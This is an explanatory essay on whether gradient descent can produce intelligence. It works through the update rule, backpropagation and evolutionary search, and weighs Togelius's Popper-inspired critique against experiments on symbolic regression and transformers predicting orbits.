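# The limits of gradient descent as a route to intelligence, and the case for empiricism in machine learning

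## How gradient descent learns, and what empiricism means here

Gradient descent is a way to tune a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers. The computer measures how wrong the model's output is, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error fastest, makes those changes, and repeats. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed the idea in 1847 for solving equations. Engineers now use it to train nearly every major AI system, from image classifiers to chatbots.

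Researchers have long argued, partly on philosophical grounds, over whether gradient descent is enough to produce intelligence. *Empiricism and the limits of gradient descent* (Togelius, 2018) argues that the method generalises from observations, as empiricist philosophers thought people do, and so cannot invent concepts or theories. Other critics point to different limits, such as problems where small steps give no guidance. Defenders answer that learning from data, with little built-in knowledge, has a better record than the alternatives.

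### Weights, loss and the update rule

A neural network is a function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes other numbers from them by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple nonlinear operations. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Changing the weights changes the output for the same input, so training a network means finding good weights.

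That takes a measure of badness, the loss: a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Since the aim is to go down, the rule subtracts:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Suppose the network has a single weight w and outputs wx. The training data consist of one example, with input x = 2 and correct answer y = 6. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)² (the half simplifies the slope formula), and its slope with respect to w is (wx − y)x. Starting from w = 0, the output is 6 too low, the loss is 18 and the slope is −6 × 2 = −12. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−12) = 1.2. The next two steps give weights of 1.92 and 2.352.

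Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, the weight that fits exactly, so after ten steps w is about 2.98. The steps shrink on their own because the slope flattens towards the bottom. With a step size of 0.25, w reaches 3 in one step. With any step size above 0.5, each step overshoots by more than the last and w diverges.

Real networks stack many layers of weights, and a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes its slope by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input. In the same example, suppose one weight, u = 1, turns x into a hidden value h = ux, and a second, v = 2, turns h into the output vh. The forward pass gives h = 2 and an output of 4, so the error is −2. Going backward, the slope for v is the error times h, or −2 × 2 = −4. The share of the error that reaches h is the error times v,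 also −2 × 2 = −4, and the slope for u is that share times x, or −4 × 2 = −8. One backward pass yields the slope for every weight, whereas estimating the slopes by nudging each weight separately would take a new run of the network per weight.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the procedure widely known. They stressed that the hidden units, those between input and output, came to represent important features of the task, which earlier, simpler procedures could not achieve. Nobody specifies those features in advance. Much of the later disagreement is about whether they are concepts in the philosophers' sense.

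In large-scale training, each step uses only a sample of the data, so the procedure is called "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a family of language models with an unusually complete public record. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, and the first stage of its training took 450,000 steps, each on a sample of about 34 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

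Practitioners also refine the plain rule. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW as the default for most large language models. AdamW averages recent gradients and scales each weight's step according to how large its gradients have recently been. Muon, a newer rival, also averages gradients, then evens out the average so that a few directions don't dominate the step. In *Musec* (2026), the Muon algorithm still ends by subtracting a multiple of the result from the weights. Arguments about gradient descent in general therefore apply to both.

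### The same problem by mutation and selection

An evolutionary algorithm can train the same network without computing a slope. In the usual version, as Togelius describes it, the computer tests a population of networks on the task, throws out the worst and replaces them with copies and combinations of the better ones, each slightly altered at random. The smallest version has one parent and one mutated child, which replaces the parent if its loss is lower. The table compares the gradient descent run with one such run, using made-up random changes.

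| Step | Gradient descent: w (loss) | Random change | Child: w (loss) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (18) | none | 0 (18) | |
| 1 | 1.2 (6.48) | +0.5 | 0.5 (12.5) | yes |
| 2 | 1.92 (2.33) | −0.9 | −0.4 (23.12) | no |
| 3 | 2.352 (0.84) | +1.6 | 2.1 (1.62) | yes |
| 4 | 2.611 (0.30) | +1.1 | 3.2 (0.08) | yes |
| 5 | 2.767 (0.11) | −0.7 | 2.5 (0.50) | no |

Mutation does well in this example because there is only one weight, so a random change goes in the right direction half the time. With millions of weights, nearly all random changes make almost no progress in any particular direction that matters, while the gradient still gives a direction for every weight.

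The two methods use different information. At the start, gradient descent uses the number −12, which determines the direction and size of the step. Selection uses only the fact that the child's error, 12.5, is less than the parent's, 18. The child's error plays no part in producing the next mutation. In Togelius's example of the video game *Super Mario Bros*, a gradient-based learner can update whenever Mario picks up a coin or gets hurt, while a typical evolutionary one uses only how far Mario got along the level.

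In exchange, selection asks for less. It needs a score and nothing more, so it works where the score has no slope, and it can take a jump of 1.6 as readily as one of 0.01. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change. If the loss in the example were simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its slope would be zero almost everywhere and w would stay at 0. (Mutation would not have an easy time of it either, since every wrong candidate would score the same until one happened to be right.)

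### Where the error comes from

The update rule doesn't define what counts as an error, and the main kinds of training differ in where the error signal comes from. In supervised learning, it comes from answers that people supply, such as the names of the people in photographs of faces.

In next-word prediction, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and this kind of training can use trillions of tokens.

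In reinforcement learning there may be no right answer on file. The model acts, and receives a score for how things turned out. In the older methods that Togelius had in mind, the "correct output" combines the reward received with the model's own estimate of rewards to come. For language models, a common recipe is to sample several attempts at a problem and score each. Training then adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less so:

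change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

In reinforcement learning, the score doesn't have to be differentiable. It can simply be whether a program passes its tests, because the gradient comes from the model's probabilities and the score only weights it. The model's own attempts also determine what data it learns from, so the picture of a learner that sits and observes fits reinforcement learning less well than it fits the other two kinds.

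Today's leading models go through all of this in stages. The K2-Horizon flagship first trained on next-token prediction with about 15 trillion tokens, then with another 1.9 trillion carefully chosen ones, a stage the developers call mid-training. It next went through reinforcement learning in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, with an automatic verifier scoring the outcomes. The last stage was supervised training on demonstrations.

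Makers of closed models publish less, but what they publish matches the same outline. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, including preference data for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's model card for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro also describes supervised and reinforcement learning stages, with Muon as the optimizer.

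The later stages of training can improve a model without making it larger. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. Its developers made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and both models have 2.8 trillion parameters.

Some steps in these recipes don't use gradient descent. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of the flagship for each of the five domains, then merged the copies by arithmetic on their weights, which took a few minutes. People also chose the architecture, the data and the step sizes. So gradient descent accounts for nearly all the values of the weights in modern AI, but for much less of how the whole system came about.

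### Empiricism, rationalism and nativism

Empiricism, in philosophy, is the view that knowledge comes from experience. In the seventeenth century, John Locke asked readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", and traced its ideas to sensation and to reflection on the mind's own workings. David Hume held that our simple ideas first arise as copies of sense impressions. Both views allow the mind to start with some machinery. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, points out that Locke's mind starts without contents but has faculties, such as memory, from birth. Something with no such faculties, like a rock, cannot learn from experience.

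Empiricists need to explain how people get from particular experiences to general beliefs, and they usually propose induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses the example of inferring that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because similar-looking bread has been so far. Hume asked what justifies this step. Logic alone cannot, since the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Past success cannot either, because trusting past success is itself an induction. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper denied that science relies on induction at all. He held that people invent a hypothesis, such as that all swans are white, rather than deriving it from observation, and then test it by looking for a black swan.

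Popper called this position critical rationalism, linking it to the older tradition of rationalism, which holds that some of our concepts or knowledge do not depend on the senses. A standard example is René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which the thinker can establish without using the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) warns that almost no author fits neatly into either camp. Descartes, for example, gave sense experience a crucial role in natural science, and Locke thought reason could establish moral truths. Popper doesn't fit neatly among the rationalists either, because he treated hypotheses as guesses that may well be false, while Descartes wanted certainty from reason.

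Nativism, the view that important parts of our understanding are innate, is narrower than rationalism and more useful for arguments about machines. The linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the 1950s and 1960s. He argued that children master grammars too complex to learn from what they hear, so they must be born with some knowledge specific to language.

Everyone now accepts that minds start with some structure. Buckner, following the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, argues that empiricists and nativists disagree about what kind. Empiricists think minds start with a few general-purpose systems, such as a memory that can store anything. Nativists think there are also special-purpose systems, such as, in an extreme case, a circuit that responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue. By this standard, a neural network with layers, an update rule and a memory can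 still be an empiricist design.

Evolution seems to favour nativism because it is the obvious natural source of innate structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) observes, an empiricist could reply that evolution is also a form of learning from experience, namely the experience of the animal's ancestors.

In machine learning, "empiricism" can also mean a preference for settling questions by trial instead of by proof, here called the experimental method. This sense has little to do with Locke. The choice of sample size for K2-Horizon is a typical example. The developers tried two sample sizes on small networks of three widths, and the smaller one lowered the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out data the improvement was at most 1.1%, and at one width the result was slightly worse. They halved the planned sample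 size for the flagship on that evidence, with no theorem prescribing the change.

A researcher can adopt either kind of empiricism without the other. A mathematician can prove theorems about learners that start with almost nothing built in, and an engineer can test a heavily pre-structured robot by trial and error. Buckner proposes using the experimental method to settle the dispute about knowledge. Researchers would build some agents with abstract knowledge programmed in and others with only general capacities to learn, then compare how they do.

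### Representing, finding and doing

Claims that gradient descent "cannot learn" something often conflate three questions, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights produces that function. The one-weight network above can represent y = 3x but not y = 2x + 2, however it is trained, because its output at x = 0 is always 0. Large networks have few such limits. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a network with one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

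The solutions gradient descent can find depend on the path it takes from the starting weights. The two-weight network, with output vux, represents y = 3x perfectly at u = 1 and v = 3. But if both weights start at zero, they never move, because the slope for each weight is a multiple of the other weight and is therefore zero. Small random starting values fix this case. Other failures to find a solution are harder to fix, and they depend on the task, the data and the step size as well as the network.

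A network goes on computing after its weights stop changing. A language model with frozen weights can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. It can also write out a long chain of reasoning, or run a program and use the result to revise a guess. So even if the update rule only generalises from data, it does not follow that the system it produces can only do the same, just as a limit on natural selection is not automatically a limit on the animals it produced. The inference might still hold, but it needs a separate argument.

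Togelius's best-known example is his essay's claim that it is hard to see gradient descent ever learning F = ma, since the law is "not in the data". This could mean that no setting of the weights expresses the law, that training would never reach such a setting, or that a system trained by gradient descent could never work out the law on its own. An experiment that counts against one of these readings may not count against the other two.

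## The argument that gradient descent can only generalise from observations

The remark about F = ma belongs to a longer argument. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who has worked extensively on evolutionary algorithms for games, posted it on his blog on 27 May 2018, begging any philosophers among his readers to forgive the simplifications. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The theories at the core of human knowledge, such as F = ma, are not in the data. People have to invent them and then test them.
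2. In gradient descent, each error directly causes a particular change in the model, much as sense impressions were supposed to write on Locke's blank slate. So gradient descent is a form of empiricist induction.
3. In an evolutionary algorithm, a new variant arises independently of the error and only then faces a test. So evolution is much closer to Popper's conjecture and refutation.
4. Gradient descent therefore has the same limits as induction, and evolution can learn some things that gradient descent probably cannot.

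The first premise applies well beyond physics. Nobody can conclude that swans are white until someone has come up with the concept of a swan, which Togelius also counts as a theory. The concept implies that the bird on the water and the bird in the air are the same animal, and that swans don't radically change their shape or colour.

He conceded that in 2018 the most impressive results in deep learning all came from gradient descent, and that he had seen no evidence that evolution could do supervised learning with nearly as few examples as gradient descent could. Reinforcement learning seemed more open to him, because evolution did much better than gradient methods on some problems that small networks can solve, and it held the best results on MuJoCo, a simulator for robot control tasks. He thought gradient descent could be part of a learning machine, but never all of it. He wanted researchers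 to combine it with evolution, since human intelligence comes from both evolution and learning within a lifetime.

### Popper, Campbell and an earlier attempt

Popper's disagreement with empiricism was partly about how minds work. In his essay *The Problem of Induction* (1953, 1974), he rejected what he called the bucket theory of the mind, in which knowledge enters through the senses and accumulates. He thought people and animals learn as scientists do, by guessing and testing.

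The American psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar view in 1960 under the name "blind variation and selective retention". His posthumous *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997) restated it in three parts. First, every real gain in knowledge comes from producing variants blindly, selecting among them and keeping the survivors. Second, many processes take shortcuts, as eyes do when they spare an animal from bumping into things, but blind variation and selection produced those shortcuts. Third, each shortcut still involves some blind variation. The variation has to be blind because anyone who already knew which way to go would only be using old knowledge.

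One of Campbell's examples was the immune system, which makes many different antibodies and then mass-produces the ones that happen to disable the toxin. The rival idea is that the toxin moulds the antibody into shape. Cziko called that kind of process "instruction" in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the 1995 book *Without Miracles*. His mechanical example was a blank key that someone pushes into a lock and then cuts to match the marks the lock has left on it. He put backpropagation in the same class, and Togelius made a similar argument 23 years later.

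Cziko's previous chapter, *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, opens by observing that biologists repeatedly proposed instructive theories first and later replaced them with selective ones, for example to explain how species arose and how bacteria came to resist drugs. Selection need not replace gradient descent in the same way, because the biologists were finding out which process nature uses, whereas an engineer can build either kind and test how well it works.

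Togelius had also tried to distinguish the two families of algorithm before. *Ontogenetic and Phylogenetic Reinforcement Learning* (Togelius, Schaul and colleagues, 2009) calls a method phylogenetic, after the descent of species, if it learns only from a total score for one or more whole episodes. It calls a method ontogenetic, after the development of an individual, if it also uses what happened during an episode, such as the situations the learner encountered and the reward each one brought.

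They conjectured that ontogenetic methods would win on small problems where the learner can see everything, and wherever rewards along the way help. They expected phylogenetic methods to generally win where the situation varies continuously and part of it is hidden. They cited an earlier experiment with a car racing game in which Sarsa, a standard ontogenetic method, learned much faster than evolution but was less reliable, and evolution always reached a higher score in the end.

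The 2009 distinction is about how much information a method uses, and on that view the extra information is mostly an advantage. None of that depends on a theory of knowledge. In his 2018 essay, Togelius said the earlier paper had not reached the core of the matter, which he now thought was whether the error itself causes the change.

### Laws that are not in the data

In one sense, the first premise is true. Infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of measurements of force, mass and acceleration, and they give different predictions between the measured points. In *Machine Guessing*, a defence of Popper against claims made for AI, Miller (2011) notes that one can generalise from the same experiences in any number of ways, each with a different result.

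But an evolutionary algorithm scores its formulas on the same measurements that gradient descent uses. Two formulas that agree on all of them get the same score, so selection can't separate them unless someone adds another criterion, such as a preference for shorter formulas. If the data don't determine the law, neither method can identify it from the data alone.

"Not in the data" could also mean that the ingredients are missing. Suppose a physicist assumes that force is some power of mass times some power of acceleration:

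F = mᵖ × a^q

Taking logarithms gives log F = p log m + q log a, a linear model with two weights, p and q. Two measurements determine them. A mass of 2 kg accelerating at 3 m/s² needs a force of 6 newtons, and 4 kg at 2 m/s² needs 8. Gradient descent on the squared error converges to p = 1 and q = 1, which gives F = ma. Mutation and selection would find the same weights. Neither method produces a new idea, because the physicist had already supplied the idea of mass and the form of the equation.

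Evolution had help of this kind in the essay's own example. Togelius pointed out that researchers had used evolutionary computation to discover natural laws of similar complexity almost a decade earlier. Their program searched over mathematical expressions arranged as trees, and people had chosen both the building blocks and the quantities to measure. The choice of building blocks matters a great deal. Brette, in *The magic of Popper vs. the magic of Darwin*, gives the example of making random changes to a binary program's code and keeping the best versions, which doesn't work because a random change is far more likely to do harm than good. So evolution, too, needs someone or something to provide a representation in which small changes sometimes help.

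F = ma is also a strange standard for judging a learner. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, after centuries of other people's work on mathematics and moving bodies. Almost no one has ever derived F = ma from raw measurements, so a learner that failed to do so would be no worse than most people in this respect. The premise does establish that data alone don't determine a theory, but that gives no reason to prefer one training method over another.

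### Errors that cause changes

Togelius's description of a single gradient step holds up well. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, offers a way to make it precise. His measure is how much a creator knows in advance about how useful an idea will turn out to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closer to 0, the blinder the variation. (Blind doesn't have to mean random: trying every combination of a lock in order is blind too.)

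A gradient step is far from blind, because we can use the slope to predict how much the loss will fall. In the first step of the one-weight example, the slope was −12 and the weight moved by 1.2, so the predicted fall was 14.4. The actual fall was 11.52, from 18 to 6.48. We had no such prediction for the first mutation, +0.5.

The result of training as a whole, however, depends on the starting weights as well as the data. In the two-weight network, whose output is vux, suppose that u starts at 1 and v at 2. With very small steps, they end up near 1.36 and 2.20. If they start at −1 and −2 instead, the same data take them to about −1.36 and −2.20. These two networks happen to compute the same function, but large networks with different starting weights can agree on the training data and disagree on new inputs.

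Cziko argued in 1995 that a network stuck at a poor solution can escape only if someone restarts it with new random weights or changes its structure, which he counted as blind variation and selection. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, go further and class gradient descent itself as evolutionary. They describe an inner loop that tries new weights and keeps improvements, nested within an outer loop that tries different settings for the whole training run.

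Random weights are a rather weak conjecture, though. Unlike a scientist's guess, they have nothing to do with the problem at hand, and training revises them instead of discarding them. The settings in the outer loop are better candidates. The K2 Team, for example, proposed two sample sizes before testing them on small networks and choosing between them. But the people running the experiment made those conjectures, so Togelius could fairly reply that gradient descent did not.

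Nielson and Elton can call the inner loop evolutionary only because they define the word broadly, as any process that produces candidate solutions by any means and then narrows them down. A single-celled paramecium that keeps turning until nothing blocks its way qualifies, as do the standard algorithms for finding the shortest route on a map. This definition leaves out the feature Togelius cared about, whether the candidates arise independently of the error.

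One of their own examples suggests that neither classification is much of a guide to what a method can learn. Fitting a straight line to data by gradient descent, which they count as evolutionary, gives the same line as solving a set of equations exactly, which they don't.

### Evolution as conjecture and refutation

Togelius expected evolution to learn abstract concepts more easily because it works in "fewer and bolder strokes". In practice, though, each child is usually a slightly altered copy of a parent. A single mutation is independent of the error, but it alters a parent that was selected based on its error. In the earlier run of mutations, the weight 3.2 could only appear because 2.1 had already replaced 0.5. Averaged over many small mutations, selection can move the weights in much the same direction as the gradient does.

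Ordinary evolution doesn't look for refutations either. Popper wanted scientists to search for counterexamples, whereas a fitness function only ranks candidates. The weight 2.1 gives 4.2 where the right answer is 6, but it survives because its rival is worse. Togelius acknowledged this gap and pointed to competitive coevolution, where two populations, such as predators and prey, test each other. He also said that researchers reinvented this idea in 2014 as the generative adversarial network, which uses gradient descent instead of evolution. One network makes images, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If what makes a method Popperian is an opponent that looks for mistakes, gradient descent can be Popperian too.

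Reinforcement learning blurs the contrast further. When a language model learns from scored attempts, it first produces varied attempts, and the gradient then selects among them according to their scores. Togelius and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that policy gradient methods, the family this training method belongs to, implicitly represent a distribution of strategies, as an evolving population does.

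It isn't clear that a follower of Popper should mind where a hypothesis comes from. Miller quotes Popper's view that inventing a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor is open to it. On this view, logic applies only to testing the theory. Popper also allows, in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, that observations may suggest a guess, as long as nobody thinks they justify it. Miller is stricter and holds that experience can only exclude hypotheses, never suggest them. On Popper's less strict view, a formula produced by gradient descent would be a conjecture like any other.

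Human guesses don't seem to be very blind either. *The Predictive Creative Mind*, a paper on how people generate ideas, reports the objection that completely undirected variation would be too ineffective for the messy problems people solve. If scientists have some sense of which ideas are likely to work, then guidance isn't a defect in a learning algorithm.

It is also odd to use Popper to criticise gradient descent for being inductive. He thought that induction didn't exist and that neither people nor animals had ever used it, which is different from thinking it a poor way to learn. Either he was right, in which case gradient descent isn't induction and its successes need another explanation, or gradient descent is induction, and induction works far better than he allowed.

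Philosophers were arguing about this well before deep learning took off. *Popper and computer induction* (Gillies, 2001) responded to a claim that there is "no induction machine" and that looking for one wastes resources. According to Miller, Gillies thinks the successes of AI count against Popper's dismissal of induction. Miller disagrees because he thinks a learning machine either guesses or applies a procedure that somebody has guessed will suit the task, so the guesswork still comes first. Neither view gives Togelius the kind of learning his argument needs, one that exists and works but can never arrive at a theory.

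The third premise is therefore right about individual mutations but much weaker as an account of evolution as a whole. Evolution generates variants without using the error. It also lacks the deliberate search for counterexamples that Popper thought essential, but researchers have been able to add one to either method.

### From the update rule to the trained system

Even if every gradient step is a small act of induction, that limits the trained system only if a learning rule's limits carry over to whatever it produces. The essay doesn't argue that they do. Fleuret (2026) expressed the opposite view in the title of a talk, *Stupid learning leads to smart models*.

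Campbell's theory even gives reason to expect such a gap. In his account, blind variation and natural selection produced brains that can test an idea without the organism having to die if it fails. The process that built the brain works very differently from the thinking inside it. Togelius would need to explain why evolution can produce something cleverer than itself and gradient descent can't.

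He might answer that evolution has done so and that nobody has yet shown that gradient descent can. That was a fair reply in 2018, but it turns a question of principle into one of evidence.

Togelius's appeal to human intelligence runs into a similar difficulty. He assigned one stage to evolution and the other, learning within a lifetime, to gradient descent. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent is instead the counterpart of evolution. Training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more text than a comparably fluent person ever sees, whereas people can pick up a skill from an explanation or a handful of examples. If Buckman's analogy is the better one, in-context learning could be the counterpart of learning within a lifetime, and the combination Togelius asked for might not need an evolutionary algorithm.

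Some critics in Popper's tradition avoid these problems by objecting to what the trained system gives us rather than how it learned. In *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, Habaraduwa (2024) argues that deep networks approximate complicated functions well but explain little.

Nielson and Elton have a similar worry about statistical models, although they classify gradient descent more favourably. In the sixteenth century, even a random sample of European swans would have been all white, because black swans lived in Australia. To do better, a statistician would first have needed the theory that location might matter. The objection is serious, but it applies just as much to a network that evolution has trained on the same European swans.

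A narrower claim could still be true. Because gradient descent takes small, guided steps, it may miss solutions that an unguided jump would occasionally hit, depending on the problem. The essay's main example can't settle this, because the program that found natural laws differed from a neural network both in searching by evolution and in searching among formulas. A fair test would compare evolution and gradient descent using the same measurements and the same way of writing down a law.

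## Can gradient descent discover a law of physics?

Gradient descent finds the numbers in F = ma easily if someone supplies the form of the equation. The version F = mᵖ × a^q left only the two exponents open. Suppose the physicist also allows for a constant multiplier. Taking logarithms then gives

log F = α log m + β log a + c

The data are four measurements. Masses of 1 and 2 kg, each at accelerations of 1 and 2 m/s², need forces of 1, 2, 2 and 4 newtons. In base 2, the logarithms of the forces are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If α, β and c all start at 0, every prediction is 0, and the slopes of the loss (half the mean squared error) are −0.75 for α, −0.75 for β and −1 for c. With a step size of 0.5, training goes like this:

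| Steps | α and β | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.484 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.308 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The constant rises at first because it can account for some of the force by itself, then falls back as the exponents account for more of it. It ends at 0, which means a multiplier of 1, because physicists defined the newton as the force that accelerates 1 kg at 1 m/s².

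As before, the physicist supplied the variables and the form of the equation, and only the numbers came from the data. A wrong form would not have stopped the training. With F = αm + βa + c, gradient descent settles on

F = 1.5m + 1.5a − 2.25

which is within 0.25 newtons of every measurement. For 10 kg at 10 m/s² it gives 27.75 newtons instead of 100, and no setting of the three weights would turn the sum into a product.

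### Searching for the form of the equation

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation and its constants at the same time. The program stores each formula as a tree. The tree for m + a has the plus sign at the top and m and a below it. In the evolutionary version, mutations alter parts of a tree, and trees that fit the data well can also swap branches. On the four measurements above, m + a gives 2, 3, 3 and 4 newtons, three of which are wrong. A single mutation can change the plus sign to a times sign, which gives the exact law, m × a.

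Togelius said that evolution had already discovered natural laws, but he did not name the work he had in mind. The best-known example from that time is Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They used motion tracking to record pendulums, double pendulums and carts on springs, calculated velocities and accelerations from the positions, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for laws.

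Their main difficulty was defining what counts as a law. A search for quantities that stay constant turns up endless useless ones, such as sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 whatever x does. So they required each formula to predict how the variables change together. Take a cart on a spring with position x and velocity v, in units where x² + v² stays constant. If some formula f stays constant, the effects of small changes in x and v must cancel, so

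Δx/Δv ≈ −(∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂x)

For f = x² + v², the right-hand side is −v/x, which the program can compare with the recorded motion. For sin²x + cos²x, both slopes are zero, so the formula gives no prediction to compare.

The algorithm found different laws depending on which variables it received. With positions only, it found that a pendulum moves in a circle. With velocities as well, it found energy laws, and with accelerations too, it found equations of motion corresponding to Newton's second law. The search took a few minutes on 32 processor cores for the cart and about 30 hours for the double pendulum, or 7 to 8 hours if it started from pieces of the simpler laws. When Schmidt and Lipson removed the cosine function from the algorithm's building blocks, it used the equivalent sin(θ + π/2) instead.

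However, these equations of motion describe particular devices. The cart's equation relates acceleration to position and velocity, with the mass and spring stiffness absorbed into constants. The algorithm never produced the general statement that force equals mass times acceleration. It also returned about ten candidates for each device, and the researchers picked the final one by hand.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their method had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, a version of which *Science* had rejected. They showed that the published scoring rule gives every formula the same score for systems with more than one moving part, so Schmidt and Lipson had presumably used a different rule. They argued that the most likely alternative already contains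 physics. Depending on the choice of a sign, it rewards either a form of Newton's second law or a consequence of Hamilton's equations, which are a standard formulation of classical mechanics.

The algebra behind the first point is short and correct. The second point is a little overstated, because with one of the two signs the rule only requires a quantity that doesn't change over time. But physicists had to discover that such quantities are worth looking for.

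Togelius also argued that gradient descent could not learn trees like these even in principle, because they are not differentiable, although elsewhere in the essay he allowed that there are indirect ways. These turned out to be useful, because gradient descent can train a network to write formulas even though it can't adjust a formula's symbols directly. In deep symbolic regression, which Brenden Petersen and colleagues presented in 2021, a network writes a formula one symbol at a time, a program scores it against the data, and gradient updates make better formulas more likely. Reinforcement learning trains language models in much the same way. Another program, AI Feynman (2020), trains a network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries that split one hard search into several easier ones. In both cases people still choose the symbols and variables, as they do for evolutionary search.

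### A transformer that predicts orbits

All of these methods search among formulas. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose network that only learns to predict will learn anything like a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler could predict accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force.

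Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. It did this very well on solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet stays put. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

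The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, its answers were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that its answers implied. Newton's law says that F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between the two bodies. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including these two:

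F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that bases each answer on the two most similar examples in its training data. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's answers in all five samples.

The strange formulas are mainly evidence that the transformer's answers don't follow Newton's law. They aren't enough to conclude that the transformer contains five laws of its own, because symbolic regression returns some formula however messy the answers are.

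The control also had a considerable advantage because it was given the masses. In the simulations, planets don't pull on one another and the sun barely moves, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. But the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so to that extent, no training method could have inferred the force from the data.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. When they fine-tuned the network on simulated systems, they included two correct force values from each test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The implied law was then F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong, so missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

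### What the network generalises from

Force is only one quantity that a network might get wrong, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. To test for it, they fine-tune the network many times on small artificial tasks. For the orbits, they made 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The right answer was always a simple function of the planet's true state (its mass, relative position and relative velocity).

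A network that works from the state should give similar answers for similar states. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. Vafa and colleagues present that result as a curve rather than a single score, but they give scores for two simpler settings.

In one setting, a walker moves along a line of five positions. Starting from the first position, "right, right, left" and "right" lead to the same place, so any function of the walker's position must give both sequences the same label. The other setting is the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. One score measures how consistently the fine-tuned networks give matching answers to sequences that end in the same state, and another measures how well they separate sequences that end in different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than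 an uninformative network. The table gives the results for the transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
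| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After the transformer was trained on Othello games, its top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were no better than those of a transformer with no training on the game. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tend to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, and predicting a legal move doesn't require distinguishing between them.

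The probe may understate what the training achieved. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to say which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The trained transformer must have learned something about the board that was useful for more than choosing legal moves.

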